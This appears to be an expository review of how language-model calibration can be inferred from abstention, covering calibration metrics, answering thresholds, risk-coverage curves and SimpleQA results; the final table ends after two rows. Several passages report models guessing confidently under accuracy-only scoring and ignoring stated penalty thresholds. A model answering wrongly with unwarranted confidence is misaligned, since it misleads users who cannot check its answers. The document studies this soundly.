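# Abstention and selective answering as evidence of language-model calibration

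## Calibration and three ways to observe a model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions whether or not its training supplied the facts. Its wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its right ones. A reader who cannot check every answer needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be right, and the model itself is one possible source of that estimate.

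There are three ways to observe a model's confidence. Researchers with access to the network can read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can ask the model how sure it is. Anyone can also give the model the option to decline, then see whether it answers or replies "I don't know". Declining to answer because of uncertainty is called abstention. It matters a good deal to users because it determines whether they see a wrong answer. It is also the least precise of the three measures, because each question shows only whether the model answered, which depends on both how sure the model is and how sure it has to be before it answers.

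### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 50 of them and gets 35 (70%) right. It is 60% confident on the other 50 and gets 30 (60%) right. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues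 use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions in each bin. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons across papers.

A system can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system guessing at random between two options, and reporting 50% confidence every time, has a perfect ECE. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but is the same for right and wrong answers.

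Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, two right answers with confidences 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers with confidences 0.7 and 0.3 form four right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Halving all four confidences leaves AUROC at 0.75, because only their order counts.

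A model can discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly calibrated. If it reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, yet if half its answers are wrong its ECE is nearly 0.5. This model would abstain perfectly with a cutoff between 0.98 and 0.99, but would never abstain with a cutoff of 0.5. Good abstention therefore needs discrimination to separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration (or some substitute for it) to set a sensible cutoff. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines both properties in one number.

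Temperature scaling is a common fix for poor calibration. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number, T. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, the first option gets probability 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 2.5. It is still the more probable option, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues fitted T on held-out data, which cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% in one image classifier.

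Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, add that temperature scaling does not change AUROC, because it preserves the order of the confidences. This is exactly true with two options. With four, questions can occasionally swap places in that order, because the rescaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Even so, temperature scaling corrects the level of a model's confidence and adds almost no information about which answers are wrong.

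### One question, three readings

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which a model is asked what year the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model answers 1961, but the correct answer is 1969.

Token-probability confidence is based on the probability the network assigned to "1961" when generating it. This is easy to interpret for a short answer in a fixed format, but not in free text, where the model might equally write "In 1961" or "Johns commissioned it in 1961", and each string carries only part of that answer's probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Length can also affect the score. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81 and a twenty-token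 answer 0.12, but both score 0.9 under the geometric mean per token. Partly because the score depends on the aggregation rule, *I-CALM* (2026), an experiment on abstention prompts, uses stated confidence instead. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many replies to one question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 12 of 20 replies give 1961 as the answer, confidence is 0.6.

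Kadavath and colleagues turned the free-text problem back into a multiple-choice one. They had the model propose an answer, then showed it the question and the proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability of (A), which they call P(True). This is still a token probability, but it applies to a verdict on the answer rather than to the answer's wording. In their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more often right than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model several of its own sampled answers for comparison.

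The same researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the share that were correct as the target. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall. To test whether the models had learned more than which questions are hard in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different data. On questions that only the first could answer, its average P(IK) was 0.463, against 0.409 for the second. On questions that only the second could answer, the averages were 0.408 for the first and 0.477 for the second. A small part of the signal is therefore specific to the model.

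Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. In the Serra example, the model wrote 75% for its answer, 1961. Models can also state confidence in words. Tian and colleagues had models choose among phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities with a survey of 123 people. Stated confidence depends on how the model is asked. In the Serra example, Mei and colleagues gave the model its own earlier reasoning, which was mostly guesswork from biographical dates, and asked it to find the flaws. Its confidence in that answer fell from 75% to 20%.

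The third way to observe a model's confidence is to ask the same question but allow the model to decline. If it still answers 1961, an observer learns only that its confidence was above the cutoff it was applying. The right cutoff depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Two models with identical confidence on every question can therefore abstain at very different rates if their cutoffs differ. An observer can learn little about calibration from an abstention rate without also knowing how accurate the answers are and something about the cutoff.

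The three methods also differ in the access they require. Reading token probabilities requires the model's weights or an interface that returns logits or log-probabilities, and closed reasoning models generally offer neither, as Mei and colleagues note. Tian and colleagues worked around a closed interface by drawing ten samples per question and counting the answers, which takes more computation and gives a coarse estimate. Stated confidence and abstention need only the text of the reply, but measuring abstention requires deciding whether a hedged reply counts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that call for abstention, uses a second language model to make this decision, and that model was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample.

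Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in all three ways on the same factual questions. They first asked each question with four options and no option to abstain, and recorded the token probabilities. In a separate pass, they showed the model its answer and asked it to place its confidence in one of ten classes. Then they asked the question again with a fifth option, to abstain. The order matters because if the fifth option had been present from the start, the confidence measurement would already have contained part of the decision it was meant to predict.

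### Unknown answers, unanswerable questions and refusals

The Serra question has an answer, and a model that abstains on it does so out of its own ignorance. Another model might know. Other questions defeat every model. Kirichenko and colleagues give the case of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Their benchmark sorts such questions into six scenarios:

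- nobody has an agreed answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the facts may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context leaves out a necessary detail;
- the user's intent is unclear.

These categories describe the question and stay the same whichever model receives it, as *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes, whereas ignorance belongs to a particular model. (Stale facts sit awkwardly between the two, since a model with later training data might know them.)

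A model's confidence in its answer is different from its confidence that the question has an answer, and the difference matters for calibration. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured both in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Signals from the output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. The same signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while classifiers that read the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a network uses to compute its output, reached 0.97 to 0.99.

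Much of that last figure comes from the wording of the benchmark's questions, since a classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 0.87. Wagner then tested real questions from Reddit, some with false premises, where word choice is less informative. The hidden-state classifiers dropped to between 0.69 and 0.73, while the output probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.58, at or near chance. The gap remains, but it is smaller than it first looked. A model could still give the dog owner a dose even if its confidence were well calibrated on every answerable question.

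Models refuse harmful requests for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the model declining to help synthesize a dangerous chemical, though an early version had supplied the steps. Some authors nevertheless use "abstention" for these refusals too. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as refusal to answer and list three grounds for it: the query has no answer, the model lacks confidence, or a reply would conflict with human values. This broad definition is convenient for designing a whole system, but it makes calibration harder to infer from abstention because it includes refusals that don't reflect the model's confidence.

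There is some evidence that models internally separate recognizing an impossible question from refusing a harmful request. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave 11 models mathematical and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. A single direction in the hidden state separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.939. The average cosine between this direction and the one that governs refusals of harmful requests was 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Their main evidence covers only formal impossibility, and they allow that abstention may also arise through mechanisms they did not measure.

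### Training stages and the early findings

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. The later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on instructions paired with good replies. Preference optimization pushes it toward replies that people prefer, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, also go through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards them only for whether the final answer is correct.

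Pretraining encourages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on 60% of them, it could predict its training text better by moving a little probability away from its top answers, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage calibration in this way. If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% on questions of a certain kind, the model minimizes prediction loss by giving A a probability of 0.6, but maximizes expected reward by always picking A.

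Researchers had measured both effects before that theory was proposed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled with letters, so that a single token could represent a whole answer, the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. A model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated by comparison. Setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, though the researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

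OpenAI reported the same pattern the next year. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the pretrained GPT-4's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, and post-training significantly weakened that match. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities, but that stated confidence could recover some of the loss. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's sampled probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.068 for its stated confidence.

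Later work has mostly upheld the contrast, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still presents it as the standard picture. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format, so the format itself might cause some of the miscalibration. It plausibly does, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion*.

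The good results for base models also had an exception, on a task close to abstention. The models' probabilities had tracked their accuracy well when every option was a concrete one, but when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. "None of the above" is strictly an answer rather than an abstention, but the models did badly when they should have rejected the other options.

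## When answering beats abstaining, and how risk-coverage curves work

Whether a model should answer a question depends on its chance of being right and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If both are known, the decision is simple arithmetic. If it isn't known how bad a wrong answer is, researchers can still vary the confidence cutoff for answering and record how many questions the model answers at each cutoff and how many of those answers are wrong.

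### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering and 0 from abstaining. Answering is therefore the better choice when p > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. Answering then beats abstaining on average when the model's probability of being right is above the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 point gives t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t). A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when L = 1, and loses 0.6 when L = 3.

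Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They calculate the expected loss from a decision on the wrong side of the threshold as (1 + L) × |p − t|. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a model that answers at 70% confidence loses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points on average, and one that answers at 20% loses 2.2. A model can therefore break the rule on many borderline questions and still lose few points.

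An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for abstentions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering earns p on average, so it has the higher expected score when p > t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, convert this scheme to the one with negative marks by subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t. A right answer still earns 1, an abstention drops from t to 0, and a wrong answer drops from 0 to −t/(1 − t), which is −L. The same conversion applies to every reply, so it never changes which of two models scores higher on a set of questions.

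The choice of scale changes how large the difference looks. When t = 0.9, a lead of 1 point per question on the penalty scale is a lead of only 0.1 on the reward scale. For this reason, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of open models under stated scoring rules, uses both scales.

C. K. Chow set out the rule for pattern-recognition systems in 1970, following a related paper of 1957. In his version, the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, and the system rejects an input when its chance of error exceeds d, so t = 1 − d. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note Chow's result that d is also an upper limit on the error rate. Each answer the system gives has a chance of error no greater than d, so the average can't exceed d. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence that followed the rule at t =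 0.75 would, over many questions, get at most a quarter of its answers wrong.

Chow assumed that the system knew the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) repeats the warning for confidence scores estimated from data. Moving the cutoff fixes the problem if 90% confidence always means a 70% chance of being right, but no single cutoff suits a model that is overconfident about dates and underconfident about capital cities. The 2000 paper's remedy is a separate threshold for each class.

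### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks score accuracy, which gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In the terms above, L = 0 and t = 0, so answering beats abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being right. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, guessing a day at random earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

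Kalai and colleagues prove this in general. They assume that the grader gives every response either 0 or 1, that abstentions always get 0, and that at least one of a finite number of plausible responses gets 1. The model may have no idea which response that is. But one of them must be right, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one response has a chance above zero. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof does not depend on how well calibrated the model is. A model with a perfect grasp of its own ignorance should still guess on every question. (The proof doesn't cover tests such as AbstentionBench, where abstaining is sometimes the response that earns the credit.)

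"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

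Accuracy scoring can also reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded these results for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini, but it scores higher if each wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, with 13.9 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's 12.9. If each wrong answer loses a full point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, both lower than the zero a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

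Some human exams already penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, lists India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a test with five options and a quarter-point penalty, the confidence above which answering beats abstaining is t = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score only for candidates who can rule out at least one option. Candidates can work this out because the instructions state the penalty.

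Language models usually aren't told the penalty for a wrong answer, L. OpenAI's specification for model behavior ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, and every L above zero fits that ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does well when it is high and badly when it is low, but a model that is told the penalty can adjust its caution and do well in both cases.

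The preprint calls this ability behavioral calibration. At every stated threshold t, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. (The preprint lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The published version acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, so tests that omit it are closer to ordinary use.

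### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

A penalty is easy to state in a prompt but may be hard to choose for a real application. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that critics of cost-based rules raise this objection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021) add that the costs of errors and rejections may not be in the same units. In a clinic, for example, an error might harm a patient, while a rejection takes up a doctor's time. The alternative is to measure performance at every cutoff and let users choose one.

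El-Yaniv and Wiener split a selective system into two functions. The first, f, produces an answer to each input x. The second, g, equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, or the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the released answers, E[loss × g] / E[g]. When each answer is either right or wrong, this is the share of released answers that are wrong. The results above give GPT-5-mini a coverage of 36.8% and a selective risk of 57%, compared with 97.4% and 79% for o4-mini.

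Each of those models has only one pair of coverage and selective risk values, because it made one decision per question. With a confidence score for every answer, a researcher can compute many pairs by withholding the least confident answer, recalculating coverage and selective risk, and repeating until one answer remains. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk tends to fall as coverage falls if the score is informative. If the score is random, the expected selective risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage level, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. A flat curve therefore indicates that the score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

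Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences from 0.95 down to 0.20 and gets six right. Each row below adds the next most confident answer.

| Confidence of added answer | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk | Total score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% | +1 |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 0% | +2 |
| 0.85 | right | 30% | 0% | +3 |
| 0.80 | right | 40% | 0% | +4 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 50% | 20% | +1 |
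| 0.60 | right | 60% | 17% | +2 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 70% | 29% | −1 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 38% | −4 |
| 0.30 | right | 90% | 33% | −3 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% | −6 |

The third and fourth columns give the points of the curve. The error rate stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20%, and then climbs unevenly to the overall rate of 40%. It dips at 60% and 90% coverage because two right answers rank below wrong ones. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then rise without a dip.

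With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers four questions and scores +4, the best total in the last column. Other users might choose a different point on the same curve. A user who can tolerate errors in up to 20% of answers can take six answers, with a selective risk of 17%, while one who needs at least seven has to accept a risk of 29%.

Franc and colleagues prove that these three goals (minimize a known cost, answer as much as possible within a target risk, or minimize risk at a target coverage) all have the same kind of solution. The system finds its best answer to each question and releases the answers with the lowest chance of error, up to some cutoff, choosing randomly among ties at the cutoff if necessary. The cutoff depends on the goal, but the order in which the system releases answers is always the same. A confidence score therefore only has to rank the answers correctly,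 whatever its numerical values. Researchers can then find the cutoff from labeled examples, as Geifman and El-Yaniv showed for trained neural networks in 2017.

A penalty and a curve fit together through a formula in Moon. On the reward scale, the average gain over always abstaining is

coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − t).

A point on the curve is worth choosing only if its selective risk is below 1 − t. At t = 0.75 that limit is 25%, and the example stays below it up to 60% coverage. Answering four questions gains 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10 per question, while answering six gains 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.75) = 0.05. The point with the lowest selective risk is not always the best choice, because answering only the first question also produces no errors but gains just 0.025.

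### Areas under the curve

To compare confidence scores without choosing a cutoff, researchers commonly use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. It is the average selective risk across coverage levels, and lower is better. The ten selective risks in the example average 0.176, whereas a random order would average 0.40 and a perfect order 0.113. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk a user can expect if someone picks the required coverage at random. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', plot accuracy against the share of withheld answers, which shows the same information with both axes reversed.

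AURC depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. If some answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, so a more accurate model may have a lower AURC despite a worse confidence score. One attempted correction subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.063 in the example. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) report in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that several groups have shown the difference still depends on accuracy.

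Traub and colleagues also object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose the wrong answer in fifth place moves to first place and the four right answers above it each move down one. Selective risk is now 100% at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% and 33% at 30%, because a single error counts heavily among so few answers. AURC more than doubles, from 0.176 to 0.384, which is almost as bad as a random order. Yet the ranking is still clearly better than random, since its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.67.

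Their alternative, generalized risk, divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. The denominator stays at ten, so an early error no longer dominates. The area under this curve, AUGRC, follows from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

For the original ten questions this gives 0.12. Moving the wrong answer to first place raises it to 0.16, and a random order would give 0.20. Improving either accuracy or ranking while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, but not always AURC.

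Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On the image set CIFAR-10, one method had better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. This was due to a few confident errors out of 446, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabeled. The same could happen on a question-answering benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, where each mistake would greatly worsen the AURC of a model that was confident in the correct answer.

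AURC is still reasonable for a system that will answer only its most confident 10% of questions, because one confident error then does enough damage to justify AURC's heavy penalty. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure at a chosen cutoff but object to averaging it over all cutoffs.

### Same curve, different scores

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers in the same order of confidence, but its confidences run from 0.99 down to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. Withholding its least confident answers one by one leaves the same sets of answers as before, so its risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC are identical to the first model's. But at L = 3, all its confidences are above the threshold of 0.75, so it answers all ten questions and scores −6, while the first model answers four and scores +4.

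The first model's average confidence is 0.62, close to its accuracy of 0.60, while the second model's average is 0.945. The curve-based measures cannot detect this difference because they use only the order of the confidences. A risk-coverage curve therefore tests discrimination, and testing calibration requires a threshold fixed in advance. The curve cannot detect extreme underconfidence either. A third model with the same order but every confidence below 0.75 would produce the same curve, yet it would answer nothing at L = 3 and score 0.

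However, good decisions at a single threshold are limited evidence of calibration, because they don't require accurate probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The paper uses this to build classifiers that learn when to reject without estimating probabilities. In the ten-question example, a model that reported 0.99 for its top four answers and 0.01 for the other six would also score +4 at L = 3, even though two of those six answers are right.

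Testing many thresholds is more demanding. Moon notes that scores at single thresholds are the building blocks of proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. The Brier score is one example, and the connection takes only a few lines to work out. Use the scheme that pays t for an abstention, let t take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and let the model answer whenever its confidence p exceeds t. Then compare its score with the best possible choice in hindsight:

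- If the answer is right, the model should always have given it. It loses 1 − t whenever t is above p, which averages (1 − p)²/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the model should always have abstained. It loses t whenever t is below p, which averages p²/2.

In both cases the loss is half the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so the average over all questions is half the Brier score. The first model has a Brier score of 0.167, so it loses 0.083 points per question across the whole range of thresholds. The overconfident copy has an identical curve, but its Brier score is 0.344 and it loses 0.172 points per question.

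This calculation assumes that the model acts on its confidence, but it may not. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks that report calibration error. A model could answer every question wrong, attach 0% confidence to every answer, and have a calibration error of zero. Its users would still see only wrong answers, even though the model should have withheld them all under any penalty for wrong answers.

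### What decisions reveal about confidence

An observer who sees only a model's decisions to answer or abstain can infer only a bound on its confidence from each one. If a model follows a stated threshold of 75% and abstains, its confidence could have been 70% or 5%.

Without a stated threshold, a model's answers and abstentions don't provide even this bound. If the first model in the example uses a cutoff of 0.75 and its overconfident copy uses 0.955, both answer the same four questions and abstain on the same six. As long as the copy inflates its confidence in the same way, testing them on more questions won't reveal a difference in when they answer. Kumaran and colleagues could estimate GPT-4o's cutoff at about 77% confidence only because they had measured its confidence separately.

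Changing the incentives can greatly change how often a model abstains. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions when the prompt did not mention scoring. When Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining earned nothing, that share fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Assuming it kept its original answers, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had answered before. If the model was well calibrated, it originally answered only when its confidence was above a cutoff somewhere between 9% and 43%, because average accuracy must be above the cutoff on the questions it answered and below it on those it declined. This range could not have been worked out from the original abstention rate alone, so asking a model to answer the questions it declined is a simple way to learn more from its abstentions.

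A bad score at a stated threshold is also ambiguous, because it can come from overconfidence or from ignoring the penalty. The overconfident copy answers all ten questions at L = 3 because its confidence is above 75% on each. A model with the first model's well-calibrated confidences would also answer all ten, and also score −6, if it ignored the penalty. Moon calls a policy threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when the model's own probability of being right exceeds t. By that definition the overconfident copy complies and the model that ignores the penalty does not, though neither is behaviorally calibrated. Raising the threshold to t = 0.95 would separate them, because the copy would answer only the four questions it is most confident about, while the other model would still answer all ten.

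Repeating each question at several thresholds also gives an estimate of the model's confidence in its answer. If a model answers at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.75, its confidence is presumably between those values. More thresholds narrow the range. An experimenter can then group the questions by range and check the model's accuracy in each group. A calibrated model should get 50% to 75% of the questions in the 0.5 to 0.75 group right. In the ten-question example, that group contains two questions, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60, and the model gets one of them right. A real test would need far more questions, but it wouldn't require token probabilities or stated confidence.

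The method works only if the model's decisions are consistent. If its confidence doesn't depend on the threshold t, a model that declines a question at one threshold must also decline it at every higher one, so coverage can't rise as t rises. Moon uses both conditions as tests of compliance and finds violations in several open models. A compliant model passes both tests, but so does a model that ignores the threshold and answers every question.

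A violation may mean that the model is ignoring the threshold or responding to the wording of the prompt. But the model's confidence may also have changed between prompts, for instance because a warning about a heavy penalty led it to reason for longer and reach a different answer. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the answers. If the model gives one answer at t = 0.5 and another at t = 0.9, the two decisions need not reflect the same confidence.

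## How often models say "I don't know" on factual benchmarks

Many published abstention rates come from tests that state no confidence threshold for answering. Researchers ask a model thousands of short factual questions and count how many it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The counts depend on the model's knowledge and caution, but also on the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt and the rules for grading hedged replies.

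### SimpleQA and its three grades

OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers that should not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One human annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third annotator then answered a sample of 1,000 questions. These answers differed from the agreed ones 5.6% of the time, and half of the mismatches exposed a fault in the question or its reference answer, so the researchers estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty.

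SimpleQA is difficult on purpose. Annotators saw four replies to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A model's error rate on SimpleQA is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use.

A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up online both count as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, however tentative the addition. A reply that gives only the right answer is correct even if it says the model isn't sure. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with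 the grader on two.

"Not attempted" is slightly broader than abstention. The grader also uses it for vague answers, such as "around 100k" when the right number is 120k, and for some replies that avoid the question without admitting uncertainty.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but they show that models with similarly low accuracy can abstain at very different rates. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of the questions correctly, declined 75.3% and got 19.6% wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% correctly, declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong. Larger models from the same two companies differed in the same direction, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet declining 35.0% and GPT-4o 1.0%.

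### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and answer types, and checked reference answers against several sources. They also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content.

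Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so the researchers compensated by favoring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. Average scores were almost the same as on the original test. GPT-4o and two Claude models did significantly worse on the new set, perhaps partly because the researchers had used earlier errors by GPT-4o and a related Claude model to help select the questions.

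The new grading rules matter more for abstention. Haas and colleagues had the old grader grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Some were evasive. When asked how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, one model replied that the show never gives an exact number, though the reference answer is seven. Other replies listed several candidates without choosing one. The new rules change the grade for such a list from incorrect to not attempted. A model that often lists candidates would therefore have a lower error rate and a higher abstention rate under the new rules, even if its replies stayed the same.

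In the 2025 results, models again differed greatly in how often they answered:

| Model | Right, of all questions | No answer | Right, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
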